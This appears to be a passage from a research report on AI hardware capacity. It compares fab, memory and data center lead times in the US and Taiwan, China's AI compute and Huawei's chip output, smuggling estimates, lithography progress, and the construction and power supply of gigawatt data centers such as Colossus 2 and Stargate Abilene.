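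VerWey blames permits for part of the American delay. The data offer only limited support for this, because they measure time from the start of construction and leave out the wait for permission to build. Permit problems during construction could still cause delays, as could a shortage of experienced builders. Foreign companies, including Samsung and TSMC, own most of the large, advanced fabs in China, so the fast construction there can't be credited to Chinese chipmakers alone.

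TSMC expects to add capacity much faster at an established site. In October 2026 it said it would add another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and start volume production in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, compared with about 54 for the first Arizona fab. The comparison is a little unfair to Arizona, since TSMC may have prepared the Tainan site before announcing the project. TSMC also already makes 3-nanometer chips in Tainan, with trained crews and suppliers nearby. At other plants in Taiwan, it is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work, which avoids constructing a new building.

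### Have subsidies shortened the delay?

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside money for chip factories in the United States. In April 2024, TSMC signed a preliminary agreement for up to $6.6 billion of this funding and announced a third Arizona fab, bringing its planned investment to $65 billion (TSMC, 2024). In *Statement from President Joe Biden on CHIPS and Science Act Preliminary Agreement*, Biden (2024) credited the funding with the third fab and said the country was on track to make 20 percent of the world's leading-edge chips by 2030. The agreement also included $50 million to train local workers.

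The argument for subsidies is mainly that they affect where TSMC builds. Production in the United States often costs over 25 percent more than in Taiwan, according to an article on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. Without subsidies, a company would usually build at home, and the United States would never get the fab. TSMC announced the first fab two years before the act passed, but its announcement cited a commitment of support from the federal and state governments, so the company may already have expected a subsidy.

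There is less evidence that subsidies made construction faster. The second fab's schedule slipped by a year or more after Congress passed the act, and TSMC sped it up when customers asked. Work on the third fab began a year after the preliminary agreement and within hours of a permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, which suggests that TSMC was waiting for permission by then. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest expansion to a trade deal with Taiwan, while Wei attributes it to demand from American customers. The New York Times, as summarized by Finviz, found that neither Biden's subsidies nor Trump's tariffs had significantly changed where technology companies buy their chips.

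The $6.6 billion subsidy was about a tenth of TSMC's planned investment at the time. It probably helped persuade the company to build more in Arizona, and perhaps to commit sooner. TSMC expects to take about a year from installing the first machines to volume production at the second fab, compared with two years at the first. This is the clearest sign of faster work, but experience on the site and impatient customers explain it at least as well as the subsidy does.

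### Why a finished building is not a chip supply

A new fab first needs elevators, ventilation and other internal systems. Engineers then check that temperature, pressure and humidity are stable before they bring in the production machines, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* explains. Most machines take hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, take longest. ASML needs 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship one of its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 2,000 machines that each need an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections, or about 100,000 in total.

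Next, engineers have to reproduce a manufacturing process with thousands of steps. They run test wafers, look for defects, adjust the machines and repeat until the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) is high enough. Customers then test their designs on the new line. This work takes much longer when the process is new. TSMC expects to start trial production of A14, its next major process, in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

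The process also needs people who know how to run it. TSMC expected its first two Arizona fabs to employ 4,500 people directly. Labor problems delayed the first fab, though some involved construction unions and had little to do with running the machines. Once the fab was operating, its early yields were higher than in Taiwan, and the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* now describes its yields as comparable to Taiwan's. Training was therefore a real burden but doesn't seem to have been a lasting barrier, at least for a process TSMC had already perfected in Taiwan.

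The fab still makes only processor wafers, so its output is not yet a domestic supply of AI chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that connects the memory to the processor. The first Arizona fab had to send its early chips for customers such as Nvidia to Taiwan for packaging, according to a report cited by TrendForce. TSMC aims to offer the same kind of packaging in Arizona before 2029.

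The approximate lead times are:

- building a fab, from groundbreaking to the first machines: 20 months at the first Arizona site
- installing lithography and other machines, tuning the process and raising the yield: two years at the first fab, and about one year planned at the second
- training staff: no separate figure, since much of it overlaps with construction and installation
- building a packaging plant: up to about two and a half years in Arizona
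- relieving a shortage of HBM: more than two years, if current expectations are right

The fab takes longer to bring into production than any other input to AI chips, counting construction, installation and tuning. But the input with the longest lead time isn't always the bottleneck. In 2024 and 2025, packaging and memory each limited AI chip production more than processor wafers did. The fabs were busy, but AI chip designers could get wafers by outbidding phone makers, while they had no comparable reserve of memory to draw on.

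### The memory shortage of 2026

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that all three had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Major customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the lithography machines to equip them.

These buyers had money to spend. The four largest American AI chip designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Part of that $20 billion paid for a larger quantity of memory, since each new chip carries more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. But if a buyer can get memory now by paying more, it is hard to explain why one would offer to finance, years in advance, a production line closed to competitors.

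Fear of a glut may be part of why memory makers are holding back, much as American aircraft manufacturers feared empty factories in 1940, but customers who pay for the equipment take on much of that risk. The equipment is also scarce. TSMC, which plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion in 2026, told investors in October that supplies of chipmaking machines were tight.

Spending can relieve a chip shortage, given time. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity during 2025, and the packaging shortage eased within about a year. Epoch AI expects processor wafers to become a more serious constraint next, as new AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometer process. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target, but it is now building more 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. If wafers become the bottleneck, chip production will be limited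 by the input that takes longest to expand.

### Whose latent power is a factory in Taiwan?

American companies design and buy most AI chips, yet they depend on fabs abroad. Only one of the six fabs TSMC had planned for Arizona was operating in 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Over the next few years, TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six plants overseas. One of the world's largest packaging bases is under construction in Taibao, Taiwan, according to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026).

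In peacetime, the best test of whose latent power a factory adds to is who can direct its output. By that test, much of Taiwan's chip capacity is American latent power. American customers place the largest orders for AI chips, and their requests changed TSMC's schedule. Washington can also influence which other customers chipmakers supply. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers. New American export controls then largely closed that market, and American chip designers soon bought nearly all the available supply.

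A war over Taiwan could cut the United States off from Taiwanese fabs, which it can use only as long as they keep running and can ship their chips. Britain's use of American aircraft factories in 1940 similarly depended on ships crossing the Atlantic. China wouldn't necessarily gain the capacity the United States lost. French output fell by half under German occupation, and a captured fab would probably do much worse because it relies on foreign machines, materials and engineers.

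A report commissioned by the American chip industry in 2022 estimated that a blockade of Taiwan could cut economic output by 11 percent in the United States and 16 percent in China. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China was 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It modeled a shock to supply from Taiwan and a decoupling of economies by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

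Such tables can capture indirect dependence. A carmaker buys some chips itself, but it also buys brakes and displays that contain chips, from suppliers whose own machines contain more. If A is a table of the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, the standard way to add up these layers is

total inputs = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers direct purchases, A² covers the purchases of suppliers, and so on. China's large electronics industry is a likely reason for its high exposure, since a factory that assembles phones has to stop when the chips run out.

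The 2.7 figure could mislead about AI, though, because it describes whole economies. The standard method treats a dollar of chips in a washing machine much like a dollar of chips in a data center, and it usually assumes that firms can't substitute other inputs or draw on stocks. In a Taiwan crisis, China could lose more of its total output while the United States lost more new AI computing power, because the United States buys far more of TSMC's advanced chips and China makes some of its smaller supply itself.

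The ranking can also reverse further up the supply chain. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that China generally depends less than the United States on foreign suppliers for the materials needed to make chips. According to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026), more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy comes from China, and China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed for chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends reserves and approved second suppliers instead. New fabs in Arizona would reduce the dependence on Taiwan, but they would still need these materials.

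## China's AI chips and engineers

China makes some of its own AI chips, so losing Taiwan's factories would not cut off its whole supply. But it produces very little computing power by American standards. In 2026 Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-sixth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is holding Huawei back now, and the weakness of its chips will matter more as that shortage eases.

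### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from about 5 percent to about 14 percent, mostly because they count different chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure, just over 5 percent for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. That figure includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought, but excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The shares of 10 percent for China and 72 percent for the United States since 2022 also come from Epoch AI, but for those it counted chips by location, using customs records and data on domestic production.

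ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's separate sources of compute, which helps explain how the other figures fit together. The running totals below use its median estimates and its world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips included | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus chips from smaller Chinese designers | 1.36 million | 7% |
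| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented in other countries | 2.84 million | 14% |

The first row is close to Epoch AI's 5 percent and the third is close to its 10 percent. Some agreement is expected, because ChinaTalk took many of its inputs from Epoch AI. A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the compute needed to train and run Chinese models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range is still wide, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

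Rented chips are the hardest to assign to a country. ByteDance rents a large cluster from Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Its chips count as American by owner, Malaysian by location, and Chinese by user. They are part of China's fielded capability as long as Oracle and the American government allow it, which might not be long in a crisis. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 already requires permission for remote access to overseas data centers, according to *华为突破五层HBM技术 国产算力替代加速* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

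### Estimating the smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimates the smuggling in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine tenths of that total, one involving employees of the American server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives a median of 700,000. Combining the two simulations gives 660,000, with a 90 percent range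 of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate is the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases the assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. At the top of the resulting range for smuggling, smuggled chips would have provided most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

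Adding the 660,000 to the 10 percent that Epoch AI derives from customs records would probably be a mistake, because those records can include smuggled chips. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Huawei's output in 2026

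Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, averaging 3.9 H100-equivalents each against about 0.59 for Huawei's:

- Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents
- Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 ≈ 0.88 million H100-equivalents

The gap is therefore about 26-fold, the product of a roughly fourfold gap in the number of chips and a nearly sevenfold gap in the speed of each chip.

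Epoch AI reached the 1.5 million figure by estimating how much memory Huawei could get. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei itself expects the same number. The last column of the table applies Epoch AI's conversion method to each chip, and the rows add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
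| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign HBM. Only the 240,000 chips in the third row use HBM that China can make itself, and their combined computing power is about 0.5% of that of Nvidia's 2026 output.

Even that row is doubtful. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Either Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM is too high, or Huawei has a supplier that outsiders haven't identified.

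### The memory shortage

Before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on what Chinese companies can make and what smugglers can bring in.

Huawei has already designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its 950PR chip uses memory similar to that in phones. The chip is meant for the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to generating the answer.

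CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia makes nearly a hundred million. Epoch AI splits the difference between them into usable memory and the compute that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

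- 2026: 73 (memory) × 2.7 (compute per gigabyte) ≈ 200-fold
- 2028: 11 (memory) × 9 (compute per gigabyte) ≈ 100-fold

The memory gap shrinks quickly, but Nvidia's better chips offset most of the gain. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Both comparisons use arithmetic speed, a measure that favors Nvidia. Measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would be 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

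Huawei is also designing its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the company plans to present a design with twice as many data pins per unit area as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. A good design would help with bandwidth, but it would do little for output until a factory can make millions of stacks.

### Older machines and stacked chips

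SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. It uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slow and produces more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because it expects both companies to improve.

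Larger processors would make up for some of this, but defects make them expensive. If defects fall at random on a wafer, then

share of working dies = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimeters. At a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of those processors working, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter AI dies would work. Huawei seems to have taken this into account. Each Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimeters, where the 910C had two of about 665.

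In the longer term, Huawei plans to split a processor across two or more layers bonded on top of each other, a design it calls LogicFolding. This fits more transistors into each square millimeter and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei's 2026 phone chip, which partly uses this design, has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter than the previous one. China has decades of experience in chip packaging, and the United States does not control exports of most of the bonding equipment.

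An AI chip will be much harder to fold, since it is larger and gives off far more heat. Both dies in a two-layer stack must also work. At the defect rate above, 49 percent of stacked phone dies would work, compared with under 2 percent of stacked 800-square-millimeter dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid some of that waste, but it would not raise the yield of the dies.

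The first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, probably with layers made on a much denser process. Until its folded chip arrives, Huawei has to rely on bigger packages and faster memory. In September it brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. Moving the date forward doesn't give Huawei any more high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

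### Closing a 26-fold gap

To match Nvidia's annual output in five years, Huawei would have to grow faster than Nvidia by the fifth root of 26 every year:

Huawei's yearly growth factor = Nvidia's yearly growth factor × 26^(1/5) ≈ Nvidia's × 1.9

What that means depends on Nvidia.

| Nvidia's output | Growth Huawei needs each year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| stays at the 2026 level | 1.9-fold | 26-fold |
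| grows 2.1-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects to 2028 | 4-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| grows 2.5-fold a year, the trend for all AI chips since 2024 | 4.8-fold | about 2,500-fold |

Huawei's output of compute is growing about 1.6-fold in 2026, if one applies Epoch AI's conversion rates to the 805,000 chips that SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* counted for 2025. By comparison, the weight of aircraft that American factories built grew about 2.6-fold a year from 1940 to 1944. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Its output would have to roughly double every year to reach that level, which is still less than Nvidia makes now.

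Some critics are too pessimistic about Huawei's prospects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from 2026 would bring Huawei to 88 million H100-equivalents, not far short of what Nvidia may make in 2028. The Council must be using a much lower starting figure for Huawei's output.

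The fastest way for China to get more compute would be if the United States allowed more chip exports. According to the same article, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a year would provide about three million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's 2026 output.

### Horinger

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks its construction through satellite images and treats a building as running once the images show its cooling fans turning. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023. The first AI building was running by June 2025, twenty months later, and two more were running by August 2026.

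The site now has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, and its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts. It has 7 percent of the computing power of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have more than a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

A sixth building should open in early 2028, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950 chips. Even when full, it would add only about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes it will be three quarters full, like the rest of the area, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site. All these figures depend on guesses about which chips are inside, because the processors aren't visible in satellite images, though the cooling towers are.

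### Can Huawei make up for weak chips?

Huawei's best way so far to make up for weaker chips is to connect more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. Each has a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack and almost twice the computing power. Huawei plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later.

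In systems that large, chips far apart have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this sharing slows the chips down. Its software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. To show that the approach works, Huawei would have to keep thousands of chips busy on one job at customers' sites, probably by the end of 2027, when the larger system is due.

Bigger systems also use up scarce chips faster. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025) describes a planned cluster that would combine 64 of the 8,192-chip systems, using about 524,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 320,000 of these chips in 2026. The finished cluster would have the computing power of about 265,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's.

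The evidence from models trained on Chinese chips is stronger. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 35 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 10²⁵ operations. 50,000 older Huawei chips could perform that many in about 33 days, so the claim is feasible, though the model performs below the frontier.

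Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s would need five. Fifty thousand is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Huawei may make this year, so China can train a strong model despite its shortage of compute. The shortage limits how many experiments a lab can run before training and how many copies of the model can run afterward. Cunningham thinks the final training run may use a fifth or less of a project's compute.

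Chinese labs still seem to prefer Nvidia chips for their most important training. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but never completed a run, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be convincing evidence that this preference has changed. Huawei's 950DT is only now reaching production, so 2027 is the earliest reasonable date to expect such a model.

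### Self-sufficiency and lithography

Bernstein, a Wall Street research firm, forecast in 2025 that Chinese chips would meet 55 percent of China's demand for AI chips by 2027, up from 17 percent in 2023. The forecast could come true without China narrowing the gap with the United States, because that share also rises when imports fall. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute after official Nvidia sales paused in 2025. To change the balance, Chinese output would have to keep multiplying after it had replaced the imports.

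That would eventually require Chinese lithography machines. China bought about 180 DUV machines from abroad between 2021 and 2024, and SMIC still depends on imports to expand production with its best process. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company delivered the first five Chinese machines of the advanced "immersion" type in July 2026. Chipmakers are testing them on 28-nanometer chips, several generations behind the 7-nanometer process that AI chips need. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

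EUV is further away. A Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt EUV light source that is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's commercial machines use light sources of at least 250 watts.

Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, base their forecast on the timeline of ASML, which shipped its first EUV machines in 2006 but did not see chipmakers use them for commercial production until 2019. Allowing for a similar path, they suggest that Chinese immersion DUV machines would reach large-scale use at 7 nanometers in the mid-2030s, and Chinese EUV machines would reach large-scale use in the late 2030s.

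A single company's history is weak evidence, and China already knows that EUV works and roughly how. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines and early EUV machines by 2030. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the view that China could overtake the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters EUV while American data centers run short of electricity. But a fab needs a year or two to turn new machines into volume production, so Chinese factories would need large numbers of reliable machines by about 2029 for lithography to help close the gap by 2031.

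### Where the engineers are

Export controls have much less effect on China's supply of engineers. MacroPolo, a research group, studied where top AI researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, earned their first degree and where they worked afterward.

| Top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

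China educated far more of these researchers than it employed, and many of the others worked in the United States. Those working in the United States are part of America's fielded capability and a latent resource for China. China could in principle bring them into its own workforce quickly, because a researcher can move in months, while a fab takes years to build.

Most established Chinese researchers in the United States have stayed so far. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that 87 of 100 top Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there. The growing share of researchers employed in China is probably due more to young people who never left than to researchers returning.

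In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote five of DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. DeepSeek prefers to hire recent graduates of Chinese universities, so its staff may not be typical. But the company shows that a leading model can be built in China by a team trained mostly at home.

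Good engineers can get more out of weak chips. Meituan's team split LongCat's training across its cluster in six ways, and the company says its network layout raised training speed by about 30 percent. A gain of that size helps a single lab, but Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's, and American engineers are making their chips more efficient too.

Engineers may make the most difference in lithography, where China lacks experience rather than money. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype EUV machine in China. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted a working chip by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

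## Gigawatt data centers: construction time and electricity

AI chips need a data center with power and cooling before they can run. The largest American sites now draw more than a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The fastest took 16 months from the start of land clearing to reach that level, less than half the time TSMC needed to bring its first Arizona fab into volume production. Companies can often build data centers faster than they can get electricity to them. China is expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States is.

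### From cleared land to running chips

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, followed the usual order of work. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). A developer needs building and water permits, and usually an air quality permit for the backup diesel generators. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that construction of the first two buildings began that September. By June 2025 the first building had its chillers, the refrigeration units that cool the chips. Oracle, which owns the chips, began bringing in server racks the same month. Technicians then had to cable the racks into one network and test the system. The building was running by late September, 16 months after clearing began.

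Abilene's existing 200-megawatt substation connected the site to the grid and could supply the first two of its eight buildings. The other six needed a much larger substation, which was still unfinished in January 2026. The third and fourth buildings probably started running in May, and in September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1.

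Epoch AI allows 150 days from when a typical building's roof is finished to when its chips are running, or longer if the power or cooling equipment isn't there yet.

### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. It named five American sites that had not yet reached that size but probably would in 2026.

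A gigawatt here means a gigawatt of facility power, which is everything the site can draw. Epoch AI's newer figures are for IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. To convert them to facility power, its *Methodology* multiplies by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless Epoch AI has better information about a site. The table applies these factors to the dated power figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), *Meta Prometheus* (2026) and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), and in its page on Abilene.

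| Site | Land clearing | 1 GW, as forecast in 2025 | 1 GW, actual or latest estimate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | July 2026 | about November 2026 | 29 months |
| Prometheus, Ohio | April 2022 | May 2026 | 2027 | over 4.5 years |
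| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | April 2023 | March 2026 (borderline) | none expected | – |

Three of the five sites have reached a gigawatt. This took 1.3 to 2.4 years, and each site got there two to four months later than forecast. That range is narrower than the old one partly because it leaves out the slow projects. Fairwater Atlanta draws at most about 890 megawatts, and Epoch AI expects no further growth there. A Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that Epoch AI also tracks took 33 months to get its first building running. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* still showed no running chips in September 2026, 21 months after crews began clearing the land. Two years is a reasonable estimate for a well-run new campus, but many will take longer.

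The starting date matters here, as it did for American aircraft production. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, which would cut the site's time to reach a gigawatt from 25 months to 18. The starting date for Prometheus is probably too early, because the land Meta cleared in 2022 was for two conventional buildings that are now a small part of the site.

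### Colossus and its shortcuts

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the data centers Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis. For Colossus 1, xAI took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in 2024 and installed 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 reached the full 100,000 in early September 2024.

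In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse for Colossus 2. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that the site had 119 chillers by late August, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and concludes that xAI had done in six months what took 15 months at Abilene. Installed chillers don't show that chips are running, but Epoch AI's dates for running chips give a similar ratio. Colossus 2 reached 239 megawatts of IT power in under eight months, while Abilene took 19 months to reach 206 megawatts.

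After the first 200 megawatts or so were running, the two sites grew at more similar speeds. Colossus 2 took another eight months to pass a gigawatt of facility power, and Abilene took ten. xAI was about 13 months faster overall and gained 11 of those months before that first stage was running. The existing building and the quick power supply brought the start forward but did much less to speed up the later expansion.

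xAI got power quickly by using gas turbines. After opposition in Memphis, it put them at a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. State regulators let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit. The company rented many of the turbines and installed large Tesla batteries to help manage the supply.

This shortcut left the site open to legal challenge. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and two environmental law groups sued over turbines that they said had no permits, according to Cleanview, which tracks data center and energy projects. The groups thought there were 33 turbines, but state regulators confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A court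 could have stopped the site a month before it became the largest AI data center in the world, when Anthropic was about to start using it. Colossus 2 has kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Data centers* now puts its IT power at 1,246 megawatts.

Meta tried a different shortcut at Prometheus by putting chips in weatherproof tents. This cut construction time in half, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, but the gas plants didn't keep up with the tents. Cleanview reports that work on the first plant began in June 2025. At the end of August 2026, that plant was running at about 69 percent of capacity, and twelve finished tents at the northern end of the site still had no power. Epoch AI expects six of them to remain without it until about July 2028, when a third plant should be ready.

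### Watching construction from orbit

Large data centers are hard to hide. They have cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Free satellite images, taken every few days, show cleared land and new roofs. Sharper commercial images let Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans. From the type and size of the equipment they estimate its capacity, and then

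IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

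When Epoch AI can get a count of chips, it relies on that more than on a count of fans. SpaceX disclosed that the first chips at Colossus 2 used about 210 megawatts of server power. Multiplying that by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment gives the 239 megawatts above.

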